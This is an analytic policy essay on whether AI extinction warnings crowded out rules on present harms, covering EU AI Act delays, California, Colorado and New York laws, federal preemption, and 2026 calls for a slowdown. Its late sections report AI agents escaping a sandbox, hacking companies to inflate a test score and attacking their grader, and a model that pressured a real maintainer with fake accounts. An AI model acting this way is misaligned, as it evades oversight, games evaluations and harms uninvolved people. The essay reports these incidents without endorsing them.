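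*Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the missing standards and guidelines worried businesses. The explanation is therefore credible, but it doesn't fully account for the difference in treatment, because general-purpose models have no harmonised standards either. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. It told developers to use the Code of Practice instead, although the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption that a company complies.

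A critic could argue from this that officials found a substitute for standards on advanced models but not on hiring and credit. The Commission could have done more, since the Act allowed it to write its own specifications and required it to publish guidelines. But a substitute was much easier to produce for general-purpose models, which come from a few developers who do broadly similar work, most of whom helped to draft the Code. High-risk systems include border controls, exam software, credit scores and medical devices, and thousands of organisations make or use them.

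Competitiveness was the other main reason for the changes. The omnibus refers to innovation and lower compliance costs, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects the language around it to Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes also attributes the changes to a debate about innovation, competitiveness and public protection, and none of these explanations involves rogue AI.

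In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They wanted relief from both the rules for general-purpose models and the high-risk duties, so their lobbying doesn't easily explain why only the high-risk duties were delayed.

Timing better explains why the omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Those duties had applied since August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the omnibus. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the omnibus did not suspend obligations that already applied, including the original bans. The rules against social scoring and emotion recognition at work therefore survived too. If officials had been protecting frontier safety at the expense of action on present harms, they would have had less reason to keep those bans and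 no reason to add new ones.

However, negotiators originally gave developers of general-purpose models 12 months to prepare and most other companies at least 24, and this difference later protected the rules for developers from the delay. Urgency about advanced AI may have contributed to the developers' earlier date. But the bans applied even earlier, six months after the Act came into force, and the high-risk duties needed standards, inspectors and certification bodies that did not yet exist. Negotiators could have chosen the same order just by estimating how long each part would take.

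Deregulation therefore explains the delay better than a shift of attention to existential risk does. The late standards were a real problem, but they were also a convenient argument for delay. The deregulation was selective and mostly helped the businesses that make and use high-risk systems. The omnibus even gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over the largest AI companies, including supervision of many products they build on their own models.

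The delay strengthens the rights groups' complaint about the Code. One defence of ranking discrimination lower was that the high-risk rules would deal with it, much as the British government had left bias to "other processes" when it planned Bletchley Park. Four months after the Code appeared, the Commission proposed to postpone those rules. A company that sells hiring software therefore has no duty under the Act to check it for bias until December 2027, although a developer that follows the Code already has to assess every systemic-risk model for loss of control.

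Extinction warnings could still have contributed to that gap if the Commission's staff put off work on high-risk guidelines to finish the Code. Staffing records and internal timetables from 2024 and 2025 would be the best evidence. But the warnings could not explain the whole delay, because the standards bodies and the member states were also late, and neither was responsible for writing the Code.

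## State AI laws in California, Colorado and New York

American states have passed most of the country's AI laws because Congress has passed very few. Governors in California and New York received bills on frontier safety and on present harms in the same year, and sometimes decided on both in the same month. These states allow a closer comparison than the national cases do, because both kinds of bill faced the same politicians and many of the same lobbyists.

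### California in 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models, and companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have had to be able to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

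Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He added that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. Two of these, Assembly Bills (AB) 2602 and 1836, protect performers from unauthorised digital copies, according to techyes' *California governor signs rules limiting AI actor clones*. Others dealt with deepfakes in elections and with sexual images.

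Present-harm bills therefore did much better than the frontier bill that September, and Swoboda and colleagues use this contrast to argue against the distraction claim. But most of the new laws were narrow, and none required employers or lenders to check their software for bias. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the election laws.

Newsom took the warnings about catastrophe seriously even though he vetoed SB 1047. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. He had heard months of argument about catastrophe when he signed the deepfake bills, and nothing in what he signed suggests that the argument had made him less interested in present harms.

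SB 1047 had a mixed group of supporters. One co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Another was Economic Security California Action, whose statement *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) presents the bill as a way to hold large technology companies accountable. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported both SB 1047 and the bills on digital copies.

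OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before. Its opposition makes it harder to believe that the company warned about extinction in order to get laws on that risk instead of on present harms. A simpler explanation is that the company was content with general warnings but disliked the bill's specific duties. After the veto, Wiener complained that developers of extremely powerful AI faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

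### The frontier law and the workplace veto of 2025

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker frontier AI bill also written by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

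Two weeks later, on 13 October, he decided on several bills about present harms. He signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends. It requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. He also signed a bill that stops anyone who develops, alters or uses AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously (California Governor's Office, 2025). This is close to what Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors wanted when they blamed people and corporations for AI's harms.

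But Newsom vetoed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It would also have banned using such systems to infer a worker's religion or to punish union activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He also vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept chatbots away from children unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. He feared that the bill might lead to "a total ban" on children's use of chatbots, Newsday (2025) reports.

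Of the events in California, this one best supports the distraction claim. Newsom signed a law about catastrophe and, within a fortnight, vetoed SB 7, a bill about unfair dismissal. Yet his reasons closely resemble those he gave for vetoing SB 1047. According to HR Dive, he objected that SB 7 imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Both times, he thought the bill had a good purpose but covered too many harmless uses of AI.

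He also mentioned forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency. In 2025, that agency completed regulations on automated decisions, and California's Civil Rights Council completed regulations on discrimination in employment. Both give businesses new duties, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. Neither needed a new vote in the legislature, so a count of bills alone would miss some of California's work on present harms.

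Lobbying probably mattered too. Technology companies had told politicians they would leave California if the state restricted AI too much, and activists thought the threat had worked, according to a Los Angeles Times story carried by Magzter. Newsom vetoed six major technology bills that year, according to *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025). Williams and Tobin-Miyaji work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigned for stronger rules.

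Supporters of AB 1064 responded to its veto by proposing a ballot initiative on children and AI. They later added a requirement for independent safety audits, which legislators had cut from SB 53, and so brought an idea from the debate about catastrophe into a proposal about harm to children.

### Unions and the workplace law of 2026

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the worker. Employees can also ask to see the data behind the decision, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). The duties start on 1 July 2027, the law firm Wiley writes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

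This bill is narrower than SB 7, which also covered hiring and promotion and included the broad notification duties that Newsom disliked. He signed the new bill on 30 September. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) calls the new bill's ban on dismissals decided only by AI the first in the country.

Unions had also become more demanding. They wanted Newsom to sign nine AI bills and told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a health care company, welcomed the result. Her employer's software scores her for empathy, and she told Johnson that she struggles to score well because she has a hoarse voice.

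The narrower text and the unions' influence over Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, explain why he rejected one workplace bill and accepted the next much better than alarm about advanced AI does. That alarm can't explain the change, because it was at least as strong in 2026 as in 2025. At an event where he discussed the new worker laws, Newsom criticised President Trump for the lack of federal rules at a time when industry leaders were warning about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He had also signed a law that month requiring chatbot operators to assess risks before launch.

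The legislature also worked on present harms. It sent Newsom more than 20 AI bills that year, most of them for particular areas such as employment, education and health care (Amy Miller, *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, 2026).

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado tried a much broader approach with its 2024 law, SB 24-205, which covered "high-risk" AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out what an organisation had to do to be legally presumed to have taken that care. It had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and review the system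 every year for discrimination. It also had to notify people, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI regulation bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He worried about a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state laws that might discourage innovation, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The bill's duties were to start on 1 February 2026 but never took effect.

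Twenty-seven days after signing the law, Polis promised to revise it. In an open letter published by the State of Colorado (2024), he and two other leaders, including the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said local businesses feared high costs, job losses and difficulty raising money. They wanted to reduce the burden on small companies that merely use AI, and to have the attorney general investigate complaints afterwards instead of requiring disclosures in advance. The letter doesn't mention catastrophic risk or frontier models.

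Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, so Polis called a special session that August. GovTech reports that more than 50 civil society groups backed the AI Sunshine Act, a bill that would have kept some protections, and warned that another delay would reward "intransigence" in the negotiations. The legislature removed the bill's protections before passing it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) still refers to measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", but according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the enacted version only moved the starting date to 30 June 2026.

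In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law, arguing that parts of it violated free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general also confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

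Rodriguez introduced a replacement four days after the court order, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

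Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) kept most of the rights in the state's 2024 AI law that help an individual, but removed the duties most likely to reveal a pattern of discrimination. If a ranking program rejects a woman's job application in Denver, the employer must tell her that it uses such a program and explain the program's role within 30 days of rejecting her. She can correct wrong data about herself and ask a trained person to reconsider, though the bill requires this only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't learn from any of this whether the program rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Under the 2024 law, her employer would have had a strong reason to check.

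Enforcement also became more lenient. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed before suing. People still can't sue under the law itself, but they can use existing anti-discrimination laws.

James Coleman, who sponsored the replacement with Rodriguez, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay of its AI Act as examples. The EU agreed to the delay in May 2026, too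 late to have prompted the Colorado bill, which Rodriguez introduced on May 1, but both governments were responding to similar complaints from business.

Colorado legislators also considered three bills that year to limit police surveillance by restricting law enforcement's access to potentially identifying data, but postponed all of them indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

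### New York's two kinds of law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models, in June 2025. The original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine is $3 million. The duties start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's.

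Earlier that December, Hochul had signed two laws on AI imitations of performers. One requires advertisers to disclose when they use a synthetic performer, and the other requires consent for the commercial use of digital copies of people who have died.

New York's main law on automated decisions, the LOADinG Act of December 2024, covers the state government's own use of AI. The version legislators first passed required human oversight and regular impact assessments. An amendment in early 2025 reduced these requirements mostly to disclosure of the tools agencies use in employment decisions, an inventory of AI systems, and protection for state workers whom AI might displace. The governor and legislature therefore weakened a law on present harms after it passed, much as they later weakened the frontier AI bill.

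New York City separately requires private employers to commission bias audits of some hiring software. The city council adopted the rule in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement. Enforcement has been weak, partly because the city has relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know that a program caused their rejection.

| Bill | Kind of harm | Main duties | Outcome | Stated reason |
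|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic | Safeguards and ability to shut models down | Vetoed, September 2024 | Covered harmless uses and ignored smaller models |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic | Publish safety protocols, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Signed, September 2025 | Safety without stifling the industry |
| California SB 243 | Present | Chatbot reminders and suicide procedures | Signed, October 2025 | Protect children |
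| California SB 7 | Present | Human role in workplace decisions, broad notices | Vetoed, October 2025 | Too broad, overlapped with coming rules |
| California SB 947 | Present | Human role in discipline and dismissal | Signed, September 2026 | Put people at the centre of workplace change |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Present | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments | Signed 2024, delayed 2025, replaced 2026 | Cost, investment and conflicting state laws |
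| Colorado SB 26-189 | Present | Notices, corrections, human review | Signed, May 2026 | Balance protection with the burden on business |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Signed in weaker form, December 2025 | Match California's approach |
| New York LOADinG Act | Present | Disclose agencies' tools, protect state workers | Signed 2024, narrowed 2025 | Oversight of government AI |

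### Whether the bills competed

There is little sign that frontier bills took votes, sponsors or signatures away from bills on present harms in these three states. In California, different legislators mostly led the two kinds of bill, so Wiener's work on SB 1047 is unlikely to have taken McNerney away from workplace surveillance. Some organisations, such as SAG-AFTRA, supported both kinds. In Colorado, the bill that weakened the discrimination law won more votes than the original had. The House passed the original by 41 to 22 and the replacement by 57 to 6, while the Senate passed them by 28 to 7 and 34 to 1. The first House vote had divided largely along party lines, so Republicans who disliked the original law had a good reason to support a lighter one.

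The two kinds of bill also had many of the same opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, which it said would have stifled innovation, and lobbied against SB 7 the next year. The industry group TechNet opposed SB 1047 and gave similar warnings about entrepreneurs in Colorado. If the same lobbyists oppose both a frontier-safety bill and a workplace bill, their influence explains the failure of either one better than competition between the two does.

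Some critics of Colorado's law worried that it was too lenient rather than too strict. The attorney general's office told legislators in 2024 that the bill might have too few guardrails, and the state's AFL-CIO, a union federation, testified against it at a House hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The law therefore began with critics on both sides and few committed defenders, which made it easier to weaken.

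Musk's record is closer to what critics of the warnings suspect. He signed the pause letter and publicly supported SB 1047, and then a company he owned sued to stop Colorado's rules on discrimination. He fairly clearly wants law on catastrophe and fights law on a present harm. Still, the lawsuit attacked the Colorado law directly and didn't depend on legislators being too worried about extinction to defend that law.

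A subtler kind of competition is harder to rule out. Newsom may have been willing to annoy the technology industry only so often in one year, and signing SB 53 just before SB 7 reached him may have made him less willing to sign SB 7. His veto messages would not mention such a calculation. But he signed the companion-chatbot law and the liability law on the same day that he vetoed SB 7, so he was still willing to regulate the industry. SB 7 would also have affected employers of every kind, who had little reason to care about SB 53. The best test would be a record of Newsom's talks with lobbyists that October.

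In California, Newsom treated frontier and workplace AI bills alike. In each case, he vetoed a broad bill and signed a narrower one a year later. The frontier law came first, and its duties apply eighteen months before those of SB 947. That is an advantage, though Wiener had also started a year earlier.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have threatened both kinds of law while offering no federal frontier-safety rules in return. Colorado governor Jared Polis supported the moratorium, though EPIC notes that his attorney general was one of 40 who opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

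President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, though an order alone can't repeal them. His administration's best-known intervention in court was against Colorado's discrimination law, not SB 53. In Colorado, at least, federal pressure first targeted a protection against a present harm. This choice of target makes sense if the administration objected mainly to rules about discrimination, as it had when it revoked Biden's orders on racial equity.

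In June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The leading laboratories would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

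That wording would most obviously suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both regulate developers of frontier models, and replace them with federal rules on the same subject. SB 947 would probably survive because it regulates employers. Colorado's law is harder to classify because it mostly concerns organisations that use decision-making software, but also requires the software's developers to document their training data and the system's limitations. A company could argue that this requirement targets development.

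Unions and consumer groups objected to the draft, which proposed preempting state laws for three years. A safety group also objected because it thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two coalitions had different complaints, but both stood to lose state laws they had worked for.

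In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that might be worse for present-harm provisions. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. How much protection it would remove depends on which state laws it covers and what the duty of care includes. If it overrode workplace laws and dealt only with severe risks, Pillion and her colleagues would lose the protections Newsom had just signed, and the federal power to block dangerous models would not stop software from marking a call handler down for having a hoarse voice.

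Such a bargain would be a much clearer case of displacement than anything California, Colorado or New York did. Legislators worried about catastrophe would give up state rules on discrimination or dismissal in exchange for strong frontier-safety measures. Extinction warnings would have made that exchange more attractive, even if nobody who gave them wanted it. However, the 2025 moratorium shows that many Republicans wanted to override state laws before anyone offered frontier-safety rules as part of the deal. Without the warnings, they might have tried again to remove the state laws without replacing them.

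## AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown in 2026

The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk wanted governments to make the risk a priority, but they did not offer to slow their own AI development. In 2026, several of them accepted that they might have to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went furthest, and by the end of November he had outlined a federal law that would let the government block his own company's models. Critics responded that the industry was again drawing attention away from people AI already harms.

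### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. The agents hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

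A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. They worried that this automation was speeding up progress while companies were under intense pressure to compete.

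The signatories of the 2026 letter wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 2023 pause letter demanded much more, but campaigners wrote it. The people who signed the 2026 letter build the models and addressed their request to a government, so their letter is better evidence that developers were trying to make officials feel more urgency.

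### Coxon's resignation and the September essay

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

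Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his shares in the company to leave. This makes it hard to see his warning as advertising for Anthropic, just as it was hard to see Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as advertising for Google after he left in 2023. Coxon's complaint was also partly about how companies behave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills. Critics who want to hold corporations responsible for AI's harms could agree with that without believing that AI will kill everyone.

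Within days, Amodei (2026) published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of models might do. They had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

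He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders check the result. Axios reported in December that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

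Amodei also wrote that pausing or slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Slowing down to study them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This partly supports the critics who said in 2023 that the warnings were about machines that did not exist. But it doesn't contradict the extinction statement Amodei signed that year, because a government can prepare for a danger before there is reason to slow down.

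### What the November plan covers

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law on frontier AI with five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they begin to train it or to use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
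2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Frontier companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
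5. Legislation would moderate how fast AI's capabilities advance across the industry.

None of the five principles that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, proposed for AI rules is about discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government tests would look for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Amodei was describing a law on frontier models, and other laws could deal with hiring, so the omission of present harms doesn't prove distraction. The British government made the same argument about the Bletchley Park summit, but it was convincing only to the extent that those other laws were passed.

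Amodei had dealt with jobs separately. In June Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, alongside mandatory testing of frontier models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The economic proposals address workers who lose their jobs to AI, but offer much less to those who keep their jobs and are monitored by software, which was one of the unions' main complaints in California.

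The part of the November plan most useful to people harmed by AI today concerns tort liability, the law that lets someone sue over harm caused by another's carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that AI regulation should not weaken this liability, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to see first, and someone dies because the model misjudged her symptoms. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had passed a government test for biological weapons. But her family would get no new right to sue and no new way to find out how the model reached its decision.

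### The bargain over state laws

Amodei also wants any federal law to set mainly minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas. He is therefore not asking Congress to trade state protections against present harms for rules on frontier models. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let federal law override some state laws but leave states free to act on child safety and consumer protection.

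Some people who worry about extinction disagree about which state rules should be overridden. Mowshowitz, a writer who regards Anthropic's safety practices as badly inadequate, opposes any broad override of state rules on frontier models. But he is open to one on what he calls ordinary regulatory questions, such as content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. A senator who followed this advice would protect California's frontier law but could give up its law on companion chatbots in negotiations.

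Mowshowitz is only one commentator, and nothing suggests that he wants children to be less safe. He probably thinks that a single national rule on deepfakes would be adequate, while states may need to react quickly to dangerous models. But his position shows how displacement could happen without anyone deciding that present harms are unimportant. Negotiators would only have to treat those harms as the part of the bill where they could compromise.

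### How much the plan would slow AI

Anthropic adopted weak versions of some proposals made by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It will wait 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier do research on improving future models. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

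Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is much less impressed. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while countries negotiate an international deal. The group uses a model to estimate how much each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

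| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. It thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. The figures for the waiting periods are medians from very wide distributions, and they depend on the generous assumption that companies keep applying the rule as AI accelerates.

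The second column is relevant to present harms. A waiting period that postponed the automation of office work by four months would give legislators four more months to write rules on redundancy pay or retraining. Amodei similarly says that society needs time to deliberate. A slowdown could therefore help with future job losses, but it would not help Nicolle Pillion, the Californian call handler, because the software that scores her already exists.

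### Critics who doubt the danger

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR and had just won a Right Livelihood Award, rejects most of what the executives say about their products. In an interview on 1 October, she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when people should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports her view that the executives were lobbying to police themselves to avoid being held liable under existing laws. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (Democracy Now!, 2026) summarises her view that claims of existential risk are overblown.

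She had good reason to suspect that the executives preferred self-regulation. Two days earlier, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives had joined President Trump at the White House to sign entirely voluntary safety standards. Amodei's November essay fits her account less well. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants to keep the liability that she says executives are trying to avoid. Either he never held the position she attributed to him, or he was willing to sign a weak agreement in September while working on a stronger proposal.

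Gebru also described what was happening as regulatory capture, and the November plan does not remove that suspicion. Anthropic already hosts embedded evaluators and has begun to observe a waiting period, so it would find the plan's requirements easier to meet than a competitor that has done neither. But a company that sincerely wanted the rules would probably also try them on itself first, and gain the same advantage.

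Gil Duran raised the commercial motive more bluntly before interviewing Gebru for his podcast in November. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. They discussed the environmental harm of data centres, which Gebru thinks are not really necessary. This complaint is newer than most of those from 2023, but politicians had already taken it up by then. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that support for a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among Democrats.

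On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) called the press's interest in doomsday a misdirection. Karl Bode argued that the deadlier problem is that the regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. He may well be right about the regulators, but this makes extinction warnings a less likely cause of the neglect of present harms. An agency that can't enforce its rules because politicians have weakened it would be no better at enforcing them if newspapers ignored extinction. The coverage could still keep readers from noticing how weak the agency had become.

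Bode also stresses that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, whereas according to Fortune's headline he had been there for three years. His time there affects how much he could have seen, but the credibility of his warning does not depend only on his seniority, since Hubinger agreed with it.

### Critics who accept it

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but he fears that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other problems. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he says governments need a policy to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He also complains that reporters interview technology people and rarely ask workers or their managers.

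Mollick's version of the argument is easier to check than most from 2023. He predicts that if panic about AI turns into the belief that it will kill everyone, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. People were talking about jobs in July, when, Guggenheim reports, more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI called for action on economic disruption. But that was before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether the September warnings displaced that discussion.

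In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that presenting AI's future as either apocalypse or redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The case against data centres and AI weapons does not depend on how likely extinction is, so someone who thinks extinction quite likely could also accept it.

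Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the executives' own warnings to argue that private companies should not have so much power over the future. The magazine says AI threatens many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it leads to extinction. This reaction is some evidence against the view that doomsaying is good marketing.

David Futrelle answered the sceptics the same day Bode and Lennard published. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) argues that recent reports of AI's destructive power are a reason to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". The article appeared in The Nation, a left-wing magazine whose readers might be expected to share Lennard's suspicion of technology companies.

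### Incidents in which the victims were real

In 2023, critics could argue that rogue AI was hypothetical, while wrongful arrests were already happening. That distinction became less clear in July 2026. During testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who was not part of the test, the model attacked just as often.

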